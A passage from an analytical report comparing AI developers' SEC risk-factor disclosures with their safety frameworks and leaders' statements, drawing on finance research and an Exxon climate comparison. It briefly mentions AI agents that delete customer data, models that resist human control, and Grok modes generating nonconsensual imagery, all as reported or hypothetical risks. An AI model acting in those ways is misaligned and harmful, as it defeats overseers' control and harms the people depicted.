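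The removal of a risk deserves special attention because companies very rarely drop one they have disclosed, according to earlier research cited by Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*.

Separately, the researcher would build a timeline of what insiders believed, dating each item by when someone held the belief, not when it became public. An email from March that a court releases in November would go under March.

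Court exhibits are usually the best evidence, because they include emails and memos that people wrote at the time, often without expecting outsiders to read them. But the lawyers on each side choose documents that help their case, and a company that nobody sues produces no exhibits. Outside reviewers who have read the unredacted version of a risk report can say whether the public version gives the same impression, though the company may control who reads the unredacted version and what they can repeat.

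Staff statements, such as open letters and resignation posts, are easier to find. The people who speak out are probably more worried than those who stay quiet, and many of them own shares in the company or a competitor. A whistleblower's complaint to the SEC may contain exact dates and copies of documents, but the whistleblower gains financially if the complaint succeeds, since the SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

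Insiders also disagree. If the chief executive puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the head of safety testing puts it at 20%, no wording can reflect both beliefs. The researcher would therefore keep one timeline for management and another for technical staff. Since executives and directors sign the filings, the wording should follow management's timeline more closely, and it would be useful to know how much more closely.

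The next step is to check whether changes in the filings follow changes in what leaders believed. For example, the documents might show three moments when a developer's leaders became clearly more worried, each followed by a change to the AI wording in the company's next filing. If the company changes that wording in half of its filings anyway, all three would match by chance one time in eight. Only six frontier developers publish risk factors, and two of them have done so for less than a year, so the statistical evidence will be weak for some time.

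A mismatch between a filing and what insiders believe may be more useful evidence than a match. Luck is a poor explanation if leaders became alarmed but the company left its wording unchanged for two years, or if the company toned down a warning while its safety team was reporting worse results.

These steps would test whether filings follow internal beliefs. To test whether filings follow them better than voluntary documents do, the researcher would also have to code the company's system cards, safety frameworks and press statements in the same way, and see which documents, including the filings, changed soonest after each shift.

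### Other reasons to change the wording

Even a close match in dates can mislead, because companies have many reasons to edit their risk factors besides a change of mind.

Regulators can make thousands of companies edit their filings at once, as the SEC did with its guidance on cybersecurity. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, researchers still debate whether that guidance improved the disclosures or only lengthened them. Atkins, the SEC's chair, has also suggested a safe harbour for risk factors, which Foley & Lardner says could leave investors less prepared for "foreseeable, broad-based disruptions". If the SEC adopted it, a developer might drop a warning about AI catastrophe the following year even if nobody there believed the risk had fallen.

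SEC staff also write to individual companies. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes a letter to Eagle Materials, a building materials company. An SEC official called its warning about how markets could affect its pension assets "too broad and generic" and asked why the risk would be unique to the company. A company that gets such a letter will probably add detail whether or not it has learned anything new. Ignoring the SEC can be costly. When shareholders sued Credit Suisse for concealing its exposure to mortgage-backed securities, they relied heavily on an SEC letter that had criticised, among other things, the bank's risk factors. The bank settled for $70 million in 2011, according to Campbell and colleagues. The SEC eventually releases these letters, so a researcher can check whether one came before a change to a company's risk factors.

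Copying is harder to detect. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) cites evidence that companies often copy disclosures from others in their industry, especially from those with the same auditor. A director at one of the four biggest accounting firms said his firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors and SEC comment letters, which it uses to help clients write disclosures and to estimate how likely a draft is to attract a letter.

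The same study gives a reason why copying persists. It examined more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015 on forward-looking statements. When shareholders had sued a company, judges were less likely to find its warnings inadequate if the warnings were longer and less specific. The SEC was less likely to send a comment letter about risk factors that closely resembled those of other companies in the industry. One federal court approved a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit".

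A company that wants to avoid legal trouble has good reason to be vague and borrow its wording. The first AI developer to publish a particular warning therefore reveals more about its beliefs than the fifth. A researcher should search competitors' earlier filings for the same phrases before treating a new warning as evidence of what insiders believe.

A new law firm may also bring its own standard text. A change of firm is easy to spot in S-1s, which name the company's lawyers, but 10-Ks usually don't name them.

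A new lawsuit gives a company a reason to describe the exact harm alleged in the complaint. Past lawsuits also affect what companies write. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) recounts a 2004 case in which an appeals court refused safe-harbour protection to the medical company Baxter because its "cautionary language remained fixed even as the risks changed". The ruling encourages companies to update their warnings when their risks change, which the test depends on, but it also rewards them for making cosmetic edits every year to look attentive.

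A comparison group would help rule out some of these influences. A large software company that sells other developers' models faces the same rules and reads the same competitors' filings, but it has no frontier research staff whose fears could affect what its lawyers write. If it makes the same edit in the same quarter as a frontier developer, the cause is probably something they share. The comparison would not account for a letter or lawsuit aimed at one company, so the researcher has to look for those separately.

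### Measuring how much a text has changed

Software can compare two filings in seconds and give a score for how similar they are. One simple score divides the number of distinct words that both texts contain by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Take these two sentences:

- We may fail to detect misuse.
- We have failed to detect misuse.

They share four words ("we", "to", "detect" and "misuse"). "May", "fail", "have" and "failed" each appear in only one of them, so there are eight distinct words in total and the score is 4/8, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for two texts with no words in common to 1 for two with the same set of words.

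If the same edit were made in a risk-factor section of 69,800 words, all four of the words that changed would almost certainly appear elsewhere in it. The set of distinct words would then stay the same, and the score would be exactly 1, as if the company had changed nothing.

Other scores do only slightly better. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), a study of changes in filings and later share returns, used four. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* describes one that counts the fewest operations needed to turn one document into the other. Changing "may fail" to "have failed" takes two operations if whole words are counted. Another score uses a word processor's comparison tool and divides the number of words added or deleted by the total. For the same edit, that would be four words out of 69,800, or about 0.006%.

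A low similarity score can be just as misleading. If a company rewrites twenty pages on tax and currencies, the whole section's score will fall sharply even if every sentence about AI is unchanged.

The scores are more useful for comparing single sentences. Software can match each sentence with the most similar one in the previous version and send every pair that isn't identical to a human reader. The pair about misuse would stand out because it scores 0.5. The reader is still necessary because "our models can deceive our testers" and "our testers can deceive our models" contain the same words and score 1, despite their different meanings.

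*Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* measures changes in individual risk factors, which captured information that counting words in the whole section missed. Companies that changed their risk factors more had a lower variance risk premium, which is roughly the extra amount investors pay to protect themselves against unexpected swings in a share's price. The researchers concluded that new disclosures had made investors less uncertain about how risky the companies were.

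### What finance research has found

Campbell and colleagues found that risk factors contained real information, although critics have long dismissed them as boilerplate. Their paper quotes one analyst of share offerings, who told Reuters in 2005 that risk factors were "almost meant not to be read, or relied upon". It also quotes the gun maker Remington Arms, which warned its investors about "weather and other Acts of God".

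Researchers analysed 9,076 annual reports for 2005 to 2008, when the requirement to include risk factors in the 10-K was new. The average risk factor section had 4,902 words. They counted occurrences of more than 300 risk-related keywords, sorted by type of risk. Riskier companies disclosed more, and they wrote more about the kind of risk they faced. Companies with more debt, for example, gave more of the section to financial risk.

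The researchers then tested whether the text told investors anything new. They controlled for what the market already knew about each company's risk, so that only the unexpected part of the disclosure counted. Companies that used more risk keywords than expected went on to have more volatile share prices and a higher beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of disclosure added 2.5% to beta and 1.9% to volatility. These effects are real but small. The previous year's text and basic facts about the company explained about 80% of the variation in how much companies disclosed.

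Kravet and Muslu reached a similar conclusion in 2013 using a longer period, 1994 to 2007, and a broader measure. According to Nelson and Pritchard's summary of the study, Kravet and Muslu counted the sentences with risk-related words in the whole annual report. When the count rose, share prices became more volatile, trading around the filing date increased, and analysts' revisions to their forecasts varied more.

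Both studies measured quantity, whereas Hope and colleagues measured how specific the wording was. They used software that counts the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money. By this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" is more specific than a sentence about "one of our geographic segments" and "one supplier". Accounting students scored a sample of risk factors by hand, and their scores largely matched the software's. In 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, about 5% of words were specific in this sense. Over those years, the length of companies' risk factors grew faster than their specificity.

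Share prices moved more when companies published more specific risk factors. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity added 0.08 percentage points to the price movement over the three days around the filing, compared with an average movement of 4%. Hope and colleagues tested whether these companies' shares always moved more at that time of year by matching the 2006 specificity scores with price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk factor sections, and the effect disappeared.

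They also studied 627 cases in which Morgan Stanley analysts had given optimistic and pessimistic valuations of a company. A wide gap between the two should mean that the share price is hard to predict. This was true only for companies whose filings had highly specific risk factors, which suggests that the analysts had learned something from those disclosures.

Two of their results call for caution with AI developers. Companies that spend heavily on research were less specific, presumably to avoid helping competitors, and the effect on share prices appeared only among companies that had less to hide. Frontier developers spend heavily on research, so their vague wording may reflect trade secrecy rather than a lack of concern. The software also misses relevant details, and would give "Our model deceived its testers" a score of zero because it contains no name, date or number.

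Nelson and Pritchard asked whether fear of lawsuits improves risk factors. They compared annual reports from 1996 to 2010 by companies at high and low risk of a shareholder class action. Until 2005 the risk factor section was voluntary, and companies included it mainly for safe-harbour protection. In those years, companies at high risk of a lawsuit wrote longer sections, changed them more from year to year and used more readable language. Their disclosures were also more informative about how risky their shares would be the following year. After the SEC made the section compulsory, the other companies largely caught up and the difference in informativeness disappeared, although companies at high risk of a lawsuit still wrote significantly more.

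This is good evidence that legal pressure affects what companies disclose. It also complicates the test, since a developer that expects to be sued may revise its warnings more often even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

*Lazy Prices* offers the most encouragement for reading the changes in wording between filings. Cohen and colleagues used the complete history of US companies' regular quarterly and annual filings from 1995 to 2014. They calculated the returns from buying shares in companies that had barely changed their wording and betting against those that had changed it a lot. The strategy earned up to 188 basis points a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what the shares' risk would explain. According to NBER, that top figure came from changes in the risk-factor section. Changes also predicted later profits, news announcements and bankruptcies.

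Share prices hardly moved when the filings came out, so most investors apparently did not notice the edits. If someone at a company knew enough to change the text months before the price fell, filings do sometimes reveal what insiders know. But a trading strategy can make a lot of money from a weak average tendency across thousands of companies, even though most individual edits could be meaningless, so the average is not a reliable guide to a single sentence in one developer's 10-K.

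Investors seem to pay more attention to risk factor updates in quarterly reports (10-Qs) than in annual ones (10-Ks). *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* finds that companies that updated their risk factors in a 10-Q had significantly lower returns around the filing date than companies that did not. New paragraphs may be easier to notice in a short report than in a long one. A 10-Q update from an AI developer could also be more informative than an annual revision, because the company has decided that the change is important enough to report before the next 10-K.

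Some evidence also suggests that risk factors have become less useful. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, confirmed that share, option and bond prices reacted to unexpected disclosures in 2006 to 2008, but found significantly weaker reactions in 2009 to 2014. The link between risk factors and a standard measure of future bankruptcy risk also weakened. The decline came from newly added disclosures and, in the option and bond markets, from discontinued ones, rather than from text that companies repeated every year.

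That is discouraging for anyone who wants to learn from AI warnings, since nearly all of them are recent additions. It is also hard to reconcile with *Lazy Prices*, although the two studies measure different things. Beatty and colleagues measured how markets responded to the disclosures, while the profits in *Lazy Prices* depended on investors failing to respond at first. Neither study covers the years when AI developers began to write about catastrophic risk. The 2025 study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues covers some of those years, but it counted and classified companies' AI warnings without checking them against insiders' beliefs.

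### Share prices and public harm

Most of this research assesses risk factors by how share prices moved. That makes sense for investors, but it is a poor way to find out whether a company's leaders fear their product could kill people.

A warning in a filing can help predict a company's share price without showing that its leaders fear a catastrophe. If an AI developer warns that new laws could restrict its models, and its shares then fall because a government passes such a law, the warning gave investors useful information, but the developer's leaders may still think the law is foolish and the models are harmless.

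A test based on share prices can fail to detect a sincere warning. Campbell and colleagues measured volatility over the 250 trading days after each filing. Suppose a company's directors believe there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years, and they say so in the 10-K. The catastrophe probably won't happen in the next 250 trading days, so the test could class their warning as uninformative.

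Investors' reactions also depend on how a warning is written. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* found in experiments that people became more willing to invest when a company gave specific details about the causes of a risk, because the risk seemed more knowable. On this evidence, a frank and detailed account of how a model might escape human control could reassure investors. A rise in the share price after such a disclosure would therefore not show that the company was unworried.

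Outsiders can compare what the oil company Exxon said publicly about climate change with what its insiders believed, because researchers and journalists have obtained many of its internal documents on the subject. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, and on average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade. Managers had access to this work, and in 1982 the company circulated a summary of the science among them with an instruction not to distribute it outside the company.

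These beliefs could not have appeared in the risk factors of Exxon's annual reports at the time, because the SEC did not yet require that section. When ExxonMobil later discussed climate change there, it wrote mainly about government restrictions on emissions, which could raise its costs or reduce demand for oil and gas. Someone who used the section to date the company's awareness of climate change would have been wrong by more than twenty years. The wording was still reasonable, because the SEC asks companies how a risk affects them.

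New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018 under a state law that does not require proof of intent to deceive. The state alleged that the company told investors it planned for a certain future cost of carbon emissions while it used lower figures, or none, for some of its own projects. Much of the dispute was about voluntary reports on climate risk. After a trial in 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil because the state had not proved that the company misled any reasonable investor. He wrote that the case was about securities fraud and that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for climate change.

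The comparison with AI is imperfect because Exxon spent years casting public doubt on climate science, whereas the leaders of several AI developers have openly discussed the possibility of catastrophe. Researchers therefore have more public statements to work with. Internal documents could take much longer to become public. Exxon's early research became widely known only in 2015, when journalists published it, 33 years after managers received the summary.

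## What have Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon told investors about AI since 2018?

Microsoft gave investors its first detailed warning about AI in August 2018, and Alphabet followed six months later. Since then these two companies and Meta have added warnings about harmful chatbots, AI-assisted hackers and new laws. None of the three mentions biological weapons or loss of control in its AI risk factors, although each has published a safety framework that covers at least one of these risks. Of the four companies, Amazon has told investors the least about how its AI could harm other people.

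### Microsoft

Microsoft added a passage on AI to its 10-K of 3 August 2018, which said, "AI algorithms may be flawed. Datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information." Quartz's *Microsoft warned investors that biased or flawed AI could hurt the company's* reproduces part of the passage, which also warned that "inappropriate or controversial data practices" could put people off AI. CRN's *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business* reports that Microsoft's risk factors had never before covered AI in such detail. The passage's heading presented these problems as a danger to Microsoft, and the version in a quarterly report, quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft warns investors that its artificial intelligence tech could go awry*, ended with "reputational harm or liability".

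In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had embarrassed Microsoft by showing that its face-analysis software got the sex of about one in five darker-skinned women wrong but made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men. This public event could explain the company's warning that August at least as well as any private worry could.

By July 2024, Microsoft had extended the passage to cover AI-generated content, which it said could be "offensive, illegal, inaccurate, or otherwise harmful". It had also named OpenAI, whose models it was building into its products, as a developer of the AI it sold.

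Microsoft goes further in its 10-K for the year to June 2026. It warns that bad development or deployment practices, its own or other people's, could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society". It also says that humans may have to oversee "agentic AI systems that can take actions autonomously", that users may become harmfully dependent on AI companions, and that customers may deploy its AI in "high-risk scenarios". The passage now refers to "third parties" instead of naming OpenAI, though Microsoft still mentions the partnership elsewhere. That edit probably reflects the two companies' changing business relationship more than any view of the danger.

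Microsoft also now admits that it has "experienced, and expect[s] to continue to experience," cases in which its AI has unintended consequences, customers use it in unforeseen ways, or it operates inconsistently with the company's responsible AI policies. The Google+ and Facebook rulings encourage this change from "may" to "has." But the description would fit both an agent that deleted a customer's database and a chatbot that invented a refund policy. An investor can't tell which of these Microsoft has in mind, or whether it has seen anything worse.

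Microsoft is much more specific about ordinary hacking. In the same 10-K, it tells investors that in late November 2023 attackers linked to a foreign state guessed the password of an old test account, used it to get into company email, and reached some of its source code. It had already reported the attack in an 8-K in January 2024. Its lawyers are evidently willing to describe an incident in detail once it is public and plainly material. The AI passage describes no AI incident in similar detail.

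Microsoft warns once in its 10-K, in general terms, that customers or malicious actors may use its AI for "unintended, fraudulent, abusive, or unlawful purposes". It says more about criminals who use AI to write malicious code, pick targets and find vulnerabilities faster. Microsoft describes itself and its customers as the victims of these attacks, and does not say whose models the attackers use. The phrase "frontier model safety" appears only in a list of subjects that governments might regulate.

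### Alphabet

In February 2019, Alphabet told investors that new products using AI and machine learning could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges", which might hurt its brands, sales and results. InsideHook, citing Wired, noted that Alphabet presented itself as a leader in AI research but warned investors about the ethical risks six months after Microsoft did.

The meaning of Alphabet's sentence has hardly changed in seven years. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 says that products that use AI "raise ethical, technological, legal, regulatory, and other challenges". The company has added "regulatory" and replaced "can raise" with the slightly firmer "raise". The old and new sentences score only about 0.4 on the measure of shared words because Alphabet has also reworded the less important parts.

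The 10-K for 2025 also has a separate two-paragraph risk factor on AI. In it, Alphabet lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, defamation, cybersecurity and the protection of minors, among other issues. It says that some uses of AI may have "broad effects on society", and that it may not find and fix all problems "before they arise". Unlike Microsoft, Alphabet does not say in this passage that any of these problems has already occurred. It doesn't mention AI agents there, but in a voluntary report on responsible AI, Google (2026) described its work on identifying current and emerging risks from agentic AI and robotics.

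Some of Alphabet's wording closely resembles Microsoft's. Alphabet's heading begins "Issues in the development and use of AI may result in reputational harm", while an early Microsoft heading began "Issues in the use of AI in our offerings". Both companies now warn about effects on "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social" matters, in that order. Microsoft used its heading first, so Alphabet's lawyers may well have started from Microsoft's text. If they did, investors can learn little from the passage about what anyone at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, thinks.

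In June 2026, Alphabet set up a programme to sell up to $40 billion of new shares. Large companies usually register such sales with a short document that incorporates their latest annual and quarterly reports, so strict liability under Section 11 can extend to the risk factors in those reports. Alphabet (2026) still repeated its vague general warning about AI word for word in its 10-Q of 22 July, although it updated its risk factors on borrowing, privacy law and the dilution of existing shareholders.

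### Meta and Amazon

Meta told investors in its 10-K for 2024 that there were "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI". It was mainly warning that AI might not improve its products or profits. It also said that it might have no insight into, or control over, how others used its technology.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote both statements as typical of large technology firms, which they think tend to blame outsiders for the harm AI does to society. This is a little unfair in the case of the second statement. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone could download and run them. It could not see or control what those people did, although it had chosen to release the weights.

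By 2026, Meta had added superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to the risks it describes to investors. It now says that its work on "generative AI and superintelligence" exposes it to many risks, such as deepfakes, bias, defamation, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. These are the kinds of problems a chatbot might cause. Meta doesn't say what might go wrong with a superintelligent system in particular.

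Meta is more direct than Microsoft or Alphabet about the misuse of its own models. It says it cannot guarantee that third parties will not use them for cyberattacks, including spear phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person), or for activities that threaten people's safety "on- or offline". A biological attack would fit that description, but few investors would think of one when reading it. Meta also admits that its technical safeguards and licence terms may not work. Elsewhere in the AI risk factor, it reports inquiries about its AI and chatbots from the Federal Trade Commission, members of Congress and state attorneys general.

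Amazon has long listed AI among the many areas in which governments regulate its products. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues hand-coded the AI risk statements in filings from 50 companies, including Amazon's 10-K for 2024, and found no disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities in any of them.

| Date | Company | Wording | Added or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Microsoft | "AI algorithms may be flawed" | First detailed passage on AI, about bias and data practices |
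| February 2019 | Alphabet | "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges" | First warning about the ethical risks of AI |
| By July 2024 | Microsoft | "offensive, illegal, inaccurate, or otherwise harmful" | Adds generated content and OpenAI's name |
| January 2025 | Meta | "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" | Includes misuse by third parties |
| February 2025 | Amazon | No disclosure of dangerous capabilities | |
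| February 2026 | Alphabet | "broad effects on society" | Has a separate AI risk factor; "regulatory" added to the 2019 sentence |
| July 2026 | Alphabet | The same sentence about "challenges" | No change to that sentence |
| July 2026 | Microsoft | "We have experienced, and expect to continue to experience" | Has agents, companions and past problems; OpenAI's name dropped |
| 2026 | Meta | "generative AI and superintelligence" | Adds superintelligence to the sources of risk |

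All these companies connect harm to the public with harm to themselves. Microsoft comes closest to discussing public harm separately when it mentions harm to society, but that sentence appears under a heading about reputation, competition and liability. Item 105 requires companies to explain how a risk affects them, so this framing is weak evidence of whether management cares about the victims. The companies' choice of which harms to include is more informative.

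### What a survey of 50 companies found

The four companies' warnings look less distinctive given that 43% of all companies mentioned AI among the risk factors in their 10-Ks for 2024. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found these mentions by searching for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). When they checked a random sample of 385 matches, only two had nothing to do with AI. The search would have missed sentences that used only other terms, such as "frontier models" or "autonomous agents", so the true share may be slightly higher.

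To find out what the companies were warning about, the researchers examined the 10-Ks for 2024 of 50 companies. These were the ten largest listed American technology firms, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon; a random sample of 20 companies; and 20 that mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year but did not mention it in the description of their business. The filings contained 495 sentences about AI. The researchers discarded headings and remarks that described no risk, which left 444.

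Two of the researchers independently labeled each sentence as describing a legal, competitive, reputational or societal risk, and a sentence could have more than one label. They agreed 93% of the time on whether a sentence described a societal risk, which is high for this kind of work. They then sorted the societal risks using the MIT AI Risk Taxonomy, which is based on more than 60 earlier frameworks.

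The large technology firms averaged 17 sentences on legal risks, 11 on competition, 8 on societal risks and 2 on reputation. The societal category included privacy breaches, biased or toxic output, misinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and AI that did not work well. Across all 50 companies, misuse by outsiders and problems with privacy and security were the most common themes.

The researchers found nothing about several other risks in their taxonomy, including job losses, environmental damage, dangerous interactions between AI systems, and dangerous capabilities. The last category covers abilities that could help an AI system cause mass harm, such as skill at developing weapons or deceiving people. Frontier developers say they test for these abilities.

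The technology firms also wrote about the technical limits of AI less often than companies in other industries did. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned that nobody involved could "fully validate this process and its accuracy" when AI turned inputs into outputs. The fund has no special insight into how neural networks work, but it doesn't sell them either, whereas a developer that gave the same warning would be criticising its own product in front of its customers.

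Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe much of the wording in all three groups as boilerplate. They did not measure this systematically, so it is best taken as their judgement after reading several hundred of these sentences. Their sample of 50 companies is also too small to show how common a rare warning is across the market. The small sample matters less for the four frontier developers, because all four were in it.

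### The same weeks, two kinds of document

The 10-Ks for 2024 are especially useful because they can be compared with what three of the four companies told the public in the same weeks. Each of the three filed within about a week of publishing or revising a safety framework. Meta filed at the end of January 2025 and published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February, at almost the same time as Alphabet filed. Amazon filed a few days before it published its framework. The companies had promised at a summit in Seoul the previous May to have the frameworks ready for another in Paris that February, so the timing is not evidence of a sudden rise in concern.

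| Company | Dangers in its safety framework | Closest wording in its AI risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Biological and cyber misuse, autonomy, automated AI research (May 2024); models that resist human control (added by September 2025) | "broad effects on society" |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy (February 2025) | Unlawful use of its AI; agents that act "autonomously" |
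| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons (February 2025) | Cyberattacks by third parties; threats to people's safety |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research (February 2025) | No disclosure of dangerous capabilities in its 10-K for 2024 |

The largest gap concerns biological weapons. All four companies identified them in a framework as a danger serious enough to test for. Meta said it would stop developing a model if it found a critical risk of this kind that it could not reduce. Investors would probably want to know this, since Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. But Meta did not tell them in its 2026 AI risk factor that a safety test could make it halt development of a model.

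The gap is smaller for cyberattacks, which appear in both the frameworks and the filings. In the frameworks, the companies ask whether their own models could give attackers a dangerous advantage, but in the filings, Microsoft and Alphabet write mostly about attackers who use AI against them. Alphabet, for example, warns that criminals may use AI to impersonate senior managers.

The companies' filings also include dangers that their frameworks omit. Microsoft warns of dependence on AI companions, and Meta warns about the well-being of younger users. This is expected, because the frameworks cover only the most extreme harms, but it means that investors have read more about teenagers and chatbots than about weapons.

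Public statements by the companies' leaders are harder to compare with the filings, because few of the people who have warned about catastrophe sign the 10-K. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. None of the four is a director of Alphabet or Microsoft, or one of the officers the SEC requires to sign.

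Sundar Pichai, who signs Alphabet's 10-K, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that he thought the underlying risk of AI destroying civilisation was fairly high, though he expected humanity to rally and prevent it. The next 10-K he signed contained the two paragraphs on harmful content and liability. Of the four companies, Alphabet therefore has the clearest mismatch between what its leaders have said and what it has told investors.

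Meta's silence is easier to reconcile with its leaders' views. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, spent years dismissing fears of extinction. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which is a stronger warning than any in Meta's risk factors, but his essay was mostly about the benefits of superintelligence. As far as outsiders can judge, the risk factors would not badly mislead investors about how much Zuckerberg worries.

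### Is AI too small a part of the business, or do lawyers avoid the subject?

These companies make most of their money from something else, which may explain the silence. Alphabet earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from online advertising. *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that advertising brought in $59.36 billion of Meta's $60.80 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or almost 98%. If an accident with a model cost its developer $50 billion, that would be half the value of a company worth $100 billion but just over 1% of the value of one worth $4 trillion. The larger company could reasonably leave the risk of such an accident out of its filings.

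The argument works for limited accidents but not for catastrophes. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage would extend beyond the AI division. Lawsuits would name the whole company, and advertisers would cut spending, as Alphabet tells investors they do when the economy is weak. For a company worth $4 trillion, a 1% chance of losing all its value is an expected loss of $40 billion, however little of its revenue comes from AI.

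These companies give AI substantial attention in their filings. Alphabet writes at length about the chips, electricity, data centres and long leases that its AI requires, and about competitors whose models may be better. It also warns of rare disasters that could interrupt its services, such as an earthquake striking its data centres or a pandemic disrupting its systems. But in its AI risk factor, Alphabet does not mention the possibility that its models could help somebody cause a pandemic.

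Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability also discourages companies from admitting the limits or controversial effects of their AI. The law gives this explanation some support. Under Rule 10b-5, silence is generally safer than a half-truth, and a company that starts to describe how it tests its AI for biological weapons risks may have to describe the bad results too. Technology firms are also more reluctant to discuss technical flaws than firms that only use AI, which suggests that they are weighing the commercial and legal risks of what they disclose.

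But lawyers do let companies disclose some embarrassing facts. Microsoft describes how hackers got into its email, and Meta lists the authorities that are investigating its chatbots. A vague warning about biological misuse of AI would probably reduce a company's legal risk. If caution alone decided the wording, the filings might have begun warning about AI catastrophe years ago, as they already do about earthquakes.

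The pattern better fits a simpler explanation, that these companies tend to add an AI risk after it has caused public trouble or attracted a regulator, and then keep the wording for years. Microsoft wrote about biased data after researchers had exposed bias in its software, and Meta wrote about inquiries into its chatbots after the authorities had opened them. Lawyers who work this way need not be hiding anything, and may never have asked safety researchers about their concerns. Without internal drafts or emails, outsiders cannot distinguish this habit from deliberate avoidance. Either way, a danger that has not yet harmed anyone or led to a lawsuit or official inquiry is likely to be missing from the 10-K, even if the company is already testing its models for it.

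## What did SpaceX and OpenAI warn their investors about?

In 2026, SpaceX warned investors in detail about sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of its subsidiary xAI. SpaceX's risk factors do not mention extinction, biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. OpenAI has not yet published any risk factors, but in March 2026 CNBC reported on a document in which the company warned private investors about risks such as its dependence on Microsoft, the supply of chips and lawsuits.

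A small AI business cannot explain SpaceX's silence, though it might help explain Alphabet's or Meta's. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal valuing xAI at $250 billion. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, 61% of the company's capital spending went to AI in 2025, and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. The AI segment, which includes the social network X, brought in about a third of revenue in the quarter to 30 June, according to The Primer Desk's calculation from SpaceX's first 10-Q.

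### Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes

xAI offers ways to make Grok less restrained, and SpaceX tells investors that these are a risk. It names the "Spicy" mode of Grok's image generator and the "Unhinged" mode of its voice feature, which "may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings". SpaceX warns that such modes could produce explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and that it could then face lawsuits, lose advertisers or have to withdraw products from some countries. This passage is far more specific than most of what the older companies have written about AI, and a competitor could not copy it without having similar products.

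SpaceX also discloses that regulators and police in the United States and abroad are looking into allegations that people used its AI to make explicit images without consent, or "content representing children in sexualized contexts". It faces class actions over the same allegations. The company names Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which opened a large inquiry in February 2026 into how Grok handles Europeans' personal data, including children's, and the US Federal Trade Commission, which has asked several companies how they evaluate chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The passage does not name Britain's media regulator or California's attorney general, who both opened investigations in January.

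SpaceX warns that these inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok in January. Satter, Wang and Dastin noted in Reuters that it was unclear whether regulators could shut all of SpaceX out of a market or only xAI. This matters because Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, needs a licence in nearly every country where it operates. Elsewhere in its risk factors, SpaceX gives a precedent from August 2024, when Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time.

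By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That was less than 3% of the company's revenue that year. Under US accounting rules, a company sets money aside for a lawsuit when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. An AI catastrophe that has not happened would almost never meet that standard, so the accounts are even less likely than the risk factors to show that management fears one.

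SpaceX submitted its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 30 March, more than two months after Grok's images caused an international scandal, so it was describing a problem that newspapers had already covered at length. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quoted a sentence about the two modes from the first public S-1, of 20 May. The June amendment repeats that sentence word for word, along with the phrase about children that Satter and colleagues had quoted.

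### Warnings that resemble competitors' filings

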